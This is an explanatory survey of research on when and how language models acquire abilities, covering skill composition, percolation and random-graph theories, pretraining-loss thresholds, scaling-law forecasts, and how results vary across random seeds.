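Language models usually learn simple tasks before composite tasks that combine them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 composites during the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and one composite was to turn "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned when accuracy first reached a fixed threshold, usually 80%.

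The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs. Copying came first, then simple operations on text, and multistep arithmetic came late. But when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach such a threshold without being able to do the task.

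In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. All three involved giving the first letter of a text. The separate first-letter task used whole sentences while the composites used single words, which may have made the composites easier.

This is only weak evidence that learning the parts triggers learning the composite. A model that gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, independently, gets both right only 64% of the time, so it would reach the 80% threshold later on the composite even if there were nothing more to learn. The snapshots were also tens of billions of tokens apart, so a composite and its parts could first appear in the same snapshot even if the model learned the composite considerably later.

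A second result suggests that models must also learn to combine the parts. Liu and colleagues predicted each composite task's accuracy over training from the accuracy curves of other tasks with similar internal representations. The average error was about 11 percentage points when they could use other composites and 24 when they could use only simple tasks. Composites therefore had something in common that the simple tasks lacked. The method can't forecast a skill that no model has yet, because the representations came from prompts that a model had answered correctly.

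### Choosing between the predictions

To predict what an assessor would see before a complex skill appears, we need to know whether the skills it combines also help the model process other text, and whether a partial solution helps with the complex task.

| Do the parts help with other text? | Does a partial solution help with the complex task? | What happens before the skill is complete |
|---|---|---|
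| Yes or no | Yes | The loss on the complex task falls in steps |
| Yes | No | The complex task stays at chance, but separate tests of the parts show progress |
| No | No | Neither kind of test shows progress until a late jump |

The composite parity tasks belong in the second row. Knowing the parity of four bits doesn't help a network predict the parity of all 16, but the networks learned the four-bit parities because they were useful on other examples. An assessor who tested each part separately would have seen the networks learn it, but would have had no warning from testing only the composite.

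The last prerequisite determines when a complex skill appears only if the network can't learn that skill directly, which depends on how common the skill is relative to its parts. The timing also depends on how hard the parts are to combine. If combining them is easy, the skill should appear soon after the network learns the last part, as in the four-bit experiment by Liu and colleagues. If it is hard, there may be another plateau after the network has passed separate tests of every part.

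## Can combining many simple skills produce a threshold?

The composite parity tasks depended on a few specific parts, but most complex tasks use skills that also appear in many other combinations. With 1,000 basic skills, there are 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four, too many for the training text to contain an example of each. A network that is good at most of these combinations must have learned to combine skills it has never seen together. Theories of skill composition differ on whether this ability grows steadily or appears at a threshold.

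### Steady improvement

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, connect average loss to ability without describing how training works. They treat language as a huge collection of text pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. They assume that understanding a piece takes k basic skills, drawn at random from a long list. We can picture this as a bipartite graph, a network with two kinds of points, in which every link joins a text piece to a skill needed to understand it.

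Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood each piece of text. In an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, the text is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the question is who feared violence. The answer depends on working out what "they" refers to and knowing something about permits and demonstrations. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about randomly chosen pieces that require that skill. Its competence on a pair of skills, or a larger set, is its success rate on pieces that require all of them.

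Arora and Goyal assume that errors on these questions closely track the model's excess loss, the part of its loss that reflects misunderstanding. Most of a language model's loss is unavoidable because writers can continue a text in many ways. A small fall in total loss can therefore be a proportionally large fall in excess loss. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss.

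If a model makes mistakes on 10% of text pieces, we can't conclude that it has an error rate of about 10% on each skill, because the mistakes might be concentrated on a few skills. The random mixing of skills limits this concentration. Suppose a fraction θ of text pieces contain a mistake. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a fraction 1 − α of skills have an error rate of no more than βθ, provided that

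kθ · [βα log β + (1 − βα) log((1 − βα)/(1 − α))] > −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ).

The right-hand side reflects the number of ways to choose which texts contain the mistakes. The left-hand side reflects how unlikely random links are to concentrate those mistakes on a small group of skills. When the left-hand side is larger, no choice of texts can produce that much concentration.

Joining text pieces two at a time extends the result to pairs of skills. A joined piece is up to twice as likely to contain a mistake, but it requires 2k skills, which can be treated as k random pairs. The same formula therefore applies to pairs with 2θ in place of θ, and to sets of four with 4θ. The table applies the formula to texts that each require eight skills, and gives the highest possible error rate for the best 80% of skills, pairs or sets of four.

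| Text pieces with a mistake | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 98% | No guarantee |
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

Each time the share of texts with mistakes halves, pairs of skills reach the level that single skills had before, and sets of four reach the level that pairs had. Halving that share takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, or 100 times the compute. If a developer's training compute quadrupled every year, the number of skills a model could combine at a given level would double about every 3.3 years. Complex skills therefore improve at the same rate as elementary ones, with a delay. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

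However, the theorem doesn't rule out a jump, because it only sets a minimum level of competence. A model's actual competence on sets of four could stay close to that minimum for a while and then leap far above it.

The guarantee also depends on skills being mixed at random. If a specialised skill almost always appears with the same few others, the counting argument doesn't apply to it. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news or mathematics, but they can't predict how fast the loss falls within each one, so performance on a small cluster could still improve late and quickly. Even when the assumptions hold, any particular combination may be among the 20% that the table doesn't cover.

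### A threshold in a random graph

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* reaches a different conclusion because it defines the ability to combine skills differently. In this theory, two skills at the same level of difficulty become linked once the training text has combined them often enough and the network has learned the prerequisites of both. Crucially, the theory assumes that links can be chained, so if skill A is linked to B, and B to C, the network can combine A with C.

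Suppose the links are random, with an average of c links per skill. When c is below 1, the skills form many small, separate groups. Above 1, a single large group appears, and any two skills within it are connected by some chain. The share of skills in this group, γ, solves

γ = 1 − exp(−cγ).

A skill is outside the large group only if none of its links leads there. If each skill has c random links on average, the probability that a skill is outside the group is exp(−cγ). A task that needs five skills is certain to succeed if all five are in the large group, so its success rate is at least γ^5.

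| Average links per skill (c) | Share of skills in the large group (γ) | Minimum success on a five-skill task (γ^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |

This is a real threshold, but it produces a kink rather than a jump, since γ starts to climb from zero once c passes 1. To take γ from 10% to 90%, c must grow 2.4-fold. The five-skill task needs a similar 2.5-fold increase, but starting from a higher c. As with the product rule, adding skills delays success without making the rise steeper.

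Whether an assessor would see a jump depends on how quickly c grows with compute. If two skills need only one joint appearance in the training text to be linked, c grows in proportion to the data. Raising γ from 10% to 90% then takes about 2.4 times the data, or six times the compute when parameters and data grow together. If a link instead requires five joint appearances, and these occur at random among 1,000 skills at that level, most pairs still have fewer than five when the large group forms, and c grows roughly as the fourth power of the data. The same rise in γ then takes only about 1.2 times the data, or 1.5 times the compute. Since the theory assumes that advanced skills require more joint appearances than basic ones, it predicts the steepest rises for the most advanced skills.

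A test that mixes several levels of skill will hide much of this abruptness, because each level has its own threshold and the overall score is a weighted average of curves that rise at different scales. In one calculated example with 100 levels, most questions draw on skills from the middle levels, and the separate steps blend into a smooth S-shaped curve. In another, 40% of questions draw on skills around level 20, 40% around level 60 and 20% around level 95, and the score rises in three stages, with plateaus at about 40% and 80%. A smooth overall score can therefore hide an abrupt gain on the hardest questions, and a plateau may come before another rise.

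These thresholds come from calculations, not from measurements of trained models. The assumption that links can be chained is also strong, so we need experiments to see whether real networks infer combinations this way.

### Percolation in an artificial language

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained small transformers on an invented language whose structure they controlled. It had a grammar based on English parts of speech and rules about which words could occur together. For example, a man can be tall and walk, but a telephone can't walk. The language had 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. The networks learned to write valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and write sentences that included given words. Every training step used new sentences.

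The networks learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, they went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to doing so perfectly. Performance on unscrambling and on including given words jumped shortly afterwards. The networks took much longer to learn to choose suitable descriptions, as in "the fire was large". Accuracy on this stayed just above 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, until about step 10,000, then climbed slowly to 30–35%. A network that had only memorised the pairs it saw would have scored at most 20%, so these networks must have inferred some pairs missing from their training data.

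Lubana and colleagues explain this inference with percolation theory, again assuming that links can be chained. If the training text describes a man as tall and stoic, and a lawyer as stoic, a network can infer that a lawyer may be tall. Let p be the probability that a link exists between a given entity and a given property, E the number of entities and K the number of properties. Each entity is linked to about pK properties, and each of those to about pE entities. A chain keeps spreading if the product of these numbers is above 1, so the critical condition is

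p = 1/√(EK).

A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties passes the threshold when about 400 (0.25%) of its 162,000 possible entity-property pairs are linked. Since a network sees more pairs as training continues, the theory predicts that the number of steps before the transition is proportional to √K, where K is the number of properties, when the number of entities E is fixed. Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore double the number of steps.

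Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties and found that the point at which descriptions began to improve did move in proportion to √K. For unscrambling sentences that contained descriptions, however, the delay before improvement grew as K^1.5, so quadrupling K made the delay eight times as long. Doubling the number of entities raised this exponent to nearly 2. The researchers can't yet explain either unscrambling result, but suspect that the network must also learn other mechanisms for the task.

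The percolation model correctly predicts how the transition moves when the language changes. It doesn't predict the step at which the transition happens, because we don't know how many examples a network needs before a pair counts as linked. The predicted change is also a kink, meaning a sudden change in slope, rather than a jump. In percolation theory, the large group grows in proportion to how far p exceeds the threshold, while the networks' accuracy on descriptions grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The model doesn't explain the most abrupt change, at around step 1,000, which did not move when the researchers varied the number of descriptive properties.

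The experiment also followed networks of one size over training time, so it doesn't show whether two finished models of different sizes would fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Waiting for the slowest concept

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) found a more abrupt change in the ability to combine skills. The researchers used diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. They trained the model on only four of the eight combinations, then asked it to generate the other four.

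The closer a new combination was to the training images, the sooner the model learned it. After about 20 passes through the data, it could use blue correctly in combinations that differed from a training example in one respect. The small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two respects, appeared suddenly after about 40 passes.

Accuracy here was the product of the probabilities of getting the shape, colour and size right. Progress looked smooth when Okawa and colleagues gave separate credit for each. For the small blue triangle, colour was the last to improve, and it kept the product low until then.

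The researchers illustrate the effect with a simple formula. Suppose a skill has n independent parts, and a network that lacks a part has probability p of learning it at each step. If it never forgets a part, the probability that it has all n after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

The table gives the time at which this probability reaches 10% and 90%, in units of 1/p steps, for small p.

| Number of parts | Time to 10% | Time to 90% | Transition width |
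|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

As in the earlier example with three numbers, the width shrinks because the wait gets longer. The rise takes about three units of time whether there are five parts or 1,000, while the wait grows with the logarithm of the number of parts. The table shows what proportion of many training runs would have the skill. For any single run, we assume in the formula that the last part arrives in one step, so the complete skill does too. We can't use the formula to determine whether a real network learns the last part that quickly.

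The amount of relevant data also mattered. The researchers varied the number of images of one combination from 0 to 300. The model needed about ten images of large blue circles to start learning to change colours, and more images of large red triangles to start learning to change shapes. A further test used photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the concepts. New combinations mostly appeared in the expected order, but one appeared earlier than the theory predicts, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to the gender imbalance in the photographs.

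### Skill combination in language models

Language models provide a more realistic test, but with less control over what the model has seen. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to write a short text on a given topic that used k language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and statistical syllogism. They drew the skills at random from a list of 101 and the topics from a list of 100, and allowed at most k − 1 sentences. The researchers took more than seven minutes per answer, on average, when they tried the test themselves with four skills.

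The table shows how often each model earned full marks, which required using every skill, staying on topic, making sense and keeping within the length limit. Models had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted. OpenAI's GPT-4 marked the answers. A dash means that the researchers skipped the test because the model had done so badly with fewer skills.

| Model | Two skills | Three | Four | Five | Six |
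|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

GPT-4 is far ahead of the other models at combining three or more skills, but this doesn't show a jump with scale, because GPT-4 also differed from them in data and training methods. Meta's LLaMA-2 models are a better comparison. They improved with size at combining two skills, but the differences between them on three skills are small enough to be due to chance, since each score is based on 100 combinations.

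An apparent threshold can also move when the grader changes. The largest LLaMA-2 model scored 28% for two skills and 2% for three when GPT-4 graded it, but 90% and 47% when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged GPT-4 the more reliable grader.

Partial scores declined much more slowly than full marks as the number of skills grew. When asked for six skills, GPT-4 used an average of 84% of them. If it had succeeded or failed at each one independently, it would have used all six in about 35% of cases, and it actually did so in 29%. Most of the decline in full marks can therefore be explained without assuming that large combinations are especially difficult.

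Skill-Mix partly supports Arora and Goyal's theory. Yu and colleagues estimate that more than a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in its training text. This fits the theory's central claim that models can combine skills in new ways. Skill-Mix does not confirm the prediction of gradual improvement with size, although a later paper, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), says it does. Three sizes are too few to show whether the improvement is gradual or how fast it is. The three LLaMA-2 models were also trained on the same data, whereas the theory's estimate of one doubling assumes a tenfold increase in both parameters and data.

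### Learning how to combine

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues found that a model can be good at individual skills and still be unable to combine them. They used GPT-4 to write 13,957 short texts that each demonstrated one, two or three skills, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on different subsets. They then tested it on combinations of logic, reasoning, common-sense and similar skills. The single-skill texts included these skills, but the texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones.

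| Further training | One skill | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

After training on single skills, the model succeeded 87% of the time with one skill. If its success with each skill were independent, it would succeed with three skills 66% of the time, but it did so only 5% of the time. Training on examples of combined skills raised this figure to 37%, even though the examples used different skills from those tested. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to combine skills. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, another open model, whose score on three skills rose from 8% to 49%. To check whether GPT-4's marking was biased towards models trained on its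 own writing, they repeated the marking with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

A general ability to combine skills matters because the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, there are 100,000 sequences, and learning each from scratch would be impractical. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also derives that the error on a single sequence grows linearly with its length if the learner ignores that it consists of simpler steps.

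These gains came from a small amount of extra training, without any change in model size. Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't cover them, since it relates ability to the loss reached in pretraining. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect, which it calls a compositional threshold. Adding 500 examples that each combined two skills to 4,000 single-skill examples raised a model's score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, from −22.75 to 23.91. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 59.3. The comparison is between no combined examples and 500, so it can't show whether the score would have risen gradually with a few more examples at a time.

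A model that can't combine two skills in one answer may still be able to use them one after the other. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested models on digit-handling and record-editing skills that they could already use well individually. Average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6%, depending on the model and task, when a model had to apply two skills in a single call, but rose to between 88% and 100% when it applied them in two separate calls. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that skills combine freely once a network has learned each one. However, the digit skills combined almost perfectly with operations that the model had already seen while learning those skills. Familiarity may explain the difference, but the familiar operations were also a different kind of skill, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

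Allowing more calls can therefore produce a large gain without further training. An assessor who tests a model with single prompts could find almost no ability, while another who lets it work in stages finds that it performs reliably.

Working in stages also has limits when the chain is long. *SkillCraft* (2026) tested language models on 126 tasks in which they could save sequences of tool calls as reusable skills. When skills could call other skills, success fell rapidly with each additional layer, because the top skill works only if every skill beneath it does. An error in an early skill could also go unnoticed until a later skill reused that skill, and tracing the error through the layers often took more effort than redoing the work with simple tool calls.

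## Do abilities appear at a particular level of pretraining loss?

Researchers can also ask how low the pretraining loss must fall before an ability appears, which is simpler than studying how skills combine. They then plot performance against loss instead of model size or training time. A small network trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly count as equally advanced if they predict text equally well.

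### One curve for every model size

Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang tested this idea in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training 31 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All used the same tokenizer, much the same architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese training text. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a snapshot of each about every 43 billion tokens. They trained the other 28 on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

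The 12 tests covered six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese. On eight tests, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. Models of different sizes lay on the same curve, so models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. When the researchers plotted performance against compute instead, the models followed separate curves on most tests.

On the other four tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from history to law), C-Eval (similar questions in Chinese), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese version of GSM8K.

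Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with lower pretraining loss have it and models with higher pretraining loss do not. If we set performance at chance to zero, performance at loss L is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the loss threshold and f(L) grows as L falls.

### Converting a loss into compute

A scaling law turns a loss threshold into a threshold of size. If the amount of data is fixed and L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, a model passes the threshold when its number of parameters reaches

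N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

This would explain why Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear at a certain model size. It would also explain why that size differed between model families, since a smaller model can reach the same loss with more data.

For a worked example, we need a law that includes data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to models with 14 to 600 million parameters and obtained

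L = 1.35 + 205/N^0.283 + 16,597/D^0.435,

where D is the number of training tokens. The table shows several ways to reach a loss of 2.2 under this formula, with compute estimated as 6ND, the usual approximation. The larger models are well outside the range of the fit, so their values are rough.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 270 billion | 1.0 · 10^21 |
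| 1.5 billion | 64 billion | 0.6 · 10^21 |
| 6 billion | 25 billion | 0.9 · 10^21 |
| 32 billion | 14 billion | 2.8 · 10^21 |

A model with fewer than about 260 million parameters would never reach a loss of 2.2, however long it trained, and neither would a model of any size trained on fewer than about 7 billion tokens of fresh data. A loss threshold therefore corresponds to a curve of combinations of model size and data, rather than a single model size.

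The example also shows that a threshold can transfer badly. According to the table, a model with 6 billion parameters needs 25 billion tokens, but the 6-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues trained on 250 billion tokens was still close to chance on all four tests. Extrapolation may account for some of this gap. But the two groups also used different text and tokenizers, so a loss of 2.2 on one corpus is not equivalent to a loss of 2.2 on the other. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest comparing models on a shared set of text and correcting for the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary.

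Even on a single corpus, a small error in the threshold causes a large error in the estimate of the compute needed to reach it. If a developer divides compute between parameters and data most efficiently, the formula implies that the part of the loss above 1.35 is proportional to compute to the power −0.17. Lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 then takes about twice the compute, and lowering it to 2.0 takes almost five times as much. If the threshold could be anywhere from 2.15 to 2.25, the required compute is uncertain by a factor of two, which is half a year of growth for a developer whose training compute quadruples annually.

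### A kink observed in three training runs

The definition puts no limit on how steep f(L) can be, so it allows both sudden and gradual improvement. Suppose performance rises linearly from chance at a loss of 2.2 to its final level at 1.8. With the constants above, the transition width in compute is about 19. If the whole rise happens between 2.2 and 2.1, the width is 1.8.

The published results look more like a change in slope at a loss threshold than a jump in performance. According to the original paper, performance "gradually climbs as the loss decreases" past that threshold, though Berti and colleagues describe the improvement as abrupt.

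There is also less evidence for the threshold than the number of models suggests. None of the 28 smaller models rose clearly above chance on the four tests, so the change of slope appears only in the three long training runs. The threshold is near 2.2 on all four tests, but they cover only two kinds of task, because C-Eval is a close counterpart of MMLU, and Du and colleagues made the Chinese version of GSM8K by machine translation with human proofreading. The same three models also showed a tipping point on three BIG-bench tasks, which broadens the range of tasks but adds no training runs.

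Results from other developers' models support the common curve but provide no evidence for the threshold. Du and colleagues read losses and scores for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters from published graphs. On each of six tests, most points followed one trend, except those from early in the largest model's training. Pythia models also shared a curve on each test. But the largest Pythia model did not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and there were no LLaMA training curves for those tests, so the data from neither family could show where performance starts to rise.

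The researchers found the threshold of 2.2 by looking at the curves of models that had already crossed it. They could then predict when another model trained on the same text would begin to improve at MMLU, but they had no way to work out the threshold for an ability that no model yet had. They also warn that new tipping points may not exist at larger scales.

### Is the flat part really flat?

The threshold could be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which can hide earlier progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues described. Du and colleagues checked this by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the average probability that the model gave to the correct option, also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

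The second measure, the Brier score, began to improve earlier. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the right value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement was not progress at the task. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that ignores the questions and always answers A with certainty scores 0 on a quarter of them and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% also ignores the questions, yet it scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by learning not to favour one letter. By this argument, only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models did not get there before the threshold. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, observes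 that this moves the dispute from whether a measure is continuous to what baseline it should have.

The argument is correct about what an improving Brier score can mean, but a score above 0.75 doesn't prove that a model knows nothing. A model that always puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2, although it beats chance. The other two measures are better evidence. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so random error in accuracy near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points, and a gain of much more than one point would have been visible.

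The researchers scored the mathematics tests only by whether the final answer matched exactly and did not apply the continuous measures to them. The objection to all-or-nothing scoring is therefore unresolved for two of the four tests.

Du and colleagues also question two earlier findings of smooth progress. Xia and colleagues had found that models steadily gave more probability to the correct options in BIG-bench. But the incorrect options gained probability too, and the two diverged only near the end of training, which is a good reason to measure how well a model distinguishes correct options from incorrect ones. Du and colleagues' reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is weaker, because it depends on a guess that Schaeffer's team divided the Brier score by the number of options. If they did, only the largest model beat chance on the four tasks in question.

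### Why would there be a threshold?

No one has derived the value of 2.2 from a theory. Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks with thresholds are harder. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain the delayed improvement on MMLU, because models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. But difficulty doesn't explain why models start to improve on the harder tests at the same loss.

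Berti and colleagues point out that the relationship is only a correlation, and think that loss and ability probably have a common cause. In the quanta model, that cause would be the quanta a network has learned, since two networks with the same loss would have learned the same ones. The model would also predict a different loss threshold for each ability.

Experiments by Gu and colleagues, described in the same survey, suggest another possible cause. They mixed invented biographies into a much larger amount of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. In their explanation, training allocates a network's limited capacity to whatever reduces the loss most, so the network learns rare facts only once it is large enough that extra capacity would bring little further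 benefit on web text. The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is model size and α is the exponent for web text. With α = 0.283, doubling the model's size lets it learn facts about 2.4 times as rare.

This could explain a sharp change between models of different sizes. The change also appears in the loss on the rare facts, so it doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. But the threshold would then depend on model size and how often the material occurs, not on average loss. Only a fifth of the training text in the study by Du and colleagues was Chinese, so we would expect models to reach the threshold later on Chinese exam questions than on English ones, unless most of the relevant knowledge carries over between languages.

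### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Later work shows that average loss is a useful but incomplete guide to performance. Qin and colleagues found that when their small models reached lower loss, they also did better on benchmarks, whether they trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. By contrast, *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that open models with the same average loss could perform differently on MMLU and on a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that loss kept falling with scale in models trained on chemical data, but the benefit varied greatly from task to task.

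Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks. Performance on only 18 of them followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, it got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no clear trend, was noisy or rose in an S-shape. This test is stricter than the one Du and colleagues used, because a task with an S-shaped curve fails it even if every model lies exactly on that curve.

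A second result is a stronger objection to comparing models by their loss on a shared text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, the models trained on RedPajama did better than those trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Using the same validation text for every model would therefore make their losses comparable without settling which model is more capable, because the answer can depend on the text chosen.

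Model size and training settings can also affect performance at a given loss within one study. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the developer ByteDance, found that smaller models could beat larger ones on C-Eval at the same training loss. On GSM8K, models whose learning rate gradually fell during training did worse at a given loss than models with a constant rate. C-Eval and GSM8K are two of the four tests with a reported threshold at a loss of 2.2, so that threshold may vary with the training set-up even on one corpus.

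Xu and colleagues avoided loss on the training text altogether. They had a series of small models answer each test question 100 times and grouped questions whose success rates rose in similar ways. For each group, they fitted success to compute, C, with

g + (1 − g) · exp(−aC^(−b) − c),

where g is the success rate from guessing and a, b and c are fitted constants. They discarded groups that showed no usable trend, extrapolated the others, and estimated the full score from the questions they had kept. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55%. So forecasts can succeed without any loss threshold, but this method needs some questions on which small models are already improving. It offers nothing for a test on which they all fail every question.

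*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) provides the clearest example of ability varying separately from loss. They took models trained mostly on English and continued pretraining them on another language, either alone or in a mixture containing 20% English. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

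| Starting model and new language | Perplexity with English | Perplexity without | Accuracy with English | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Basque | 3.35 | 3.58 | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion), Basque | 2.82 | 2.79 | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion), Basque | 1.52 | 1.48 | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), Indonesian | 3.25 | 3.05 | 30.8% | 26.9% |

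In the last three rows, the model trained without English predicts the new language slightly better but does worse on tests in that language. In the first pair, the two loss curves looked very similar, but accuracy rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when the mixture included English and never rose sharply when it didn't.

Elhady and colleagues trace the difference to in-context learning, which they tested with puzzles where the model has to work out a rule from examples, such as picking the largest of three numbers. When the training data contained no English, the 7-billion-parameter model's puzzle score fell almost to zero in the first few steps of Basque training and only partly recovered. Including English for the first 10% of training prevented most of the damage. The damage didn't show up in the loss on Basque text because predicting ordinary text and following examples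 in a test are different skills.

The original claim concerned models trained from scratch on one fixed data mixture, so this result doesn't refute it. The result does show that the claim depends on that condition, which developers often violate by changing the data partway through training.

### After pretraining

Du and colleagues limited their claim to models that had received no training after pretraining and answered from prompts alone. They also note that training a model to follow instructions can improve its results on tasks it hasn't seen, including MMLU and GSM8K. Pretraining loss can't explain this improvement, because it describes the model before the extra training.

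The same problem affects most methods that developers now use to extend a model's abilities. Reinforcement learning optimises reward instead of loss. Tools can add an ability without changing the parameters, as when a model runs a program instead of doing arithmetic itself. Longer reasoning lets the same network spend more computation on each problem. Assessments could therefore find very different abilities in two systems built on the same pretrained model, even though their pretraining loss is the same. The models described earlier that failed to apply two skills in one call, but succeeded when given two calls, are a small example.

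Pretraining loss doesn't reliably show which model will do better after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, during pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on step-by-step reasoning. Models with lower pretraining loss usually reasoned better afterwards, but in three of the five groups of models, some with lower loss ended up worse than others with higher loss.

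Pretraining loss could still matter indirectly. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds, so pretraining may have to bring a skill to some minimum level first. This threshold would determine when reinforcement learning starts to work. How quickly the ability then grows would depend on the tasks, the rewards and the amount of reinforcement learning.

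## Do trained language models acquire abilities suddenly, and at predictable points?

Two language models that differ only in their random seed can reach the same pretraining loss and still have different abilities. If a plot of ability against scale includes only one training run per model size, a sudden rise could therefore come from the increase in scale or from a luckier seed at the larger size.

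### Two groups of runs

In their work on random scaling, Zhao and colleagues trained enough small networks to tell these explanations apart. For addition, they trained 200 networks of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer in a six-layer design, their scores split into the failing and successful groups described earlier. The successful group grew with network size.

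The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually with network size, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common score stayed low well past the minimum size, then jumped once successful runs outnumbered failures. A developer who trained one network of each size would probably see only the jump and might conclude that smaller networks couldn't learn the task, although some had.

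Larger networks can also be less likely to succeed. On the counting task, wider networks succeeded less often than narrower ones over part of the range of widths, though the successful networks kept getting better.

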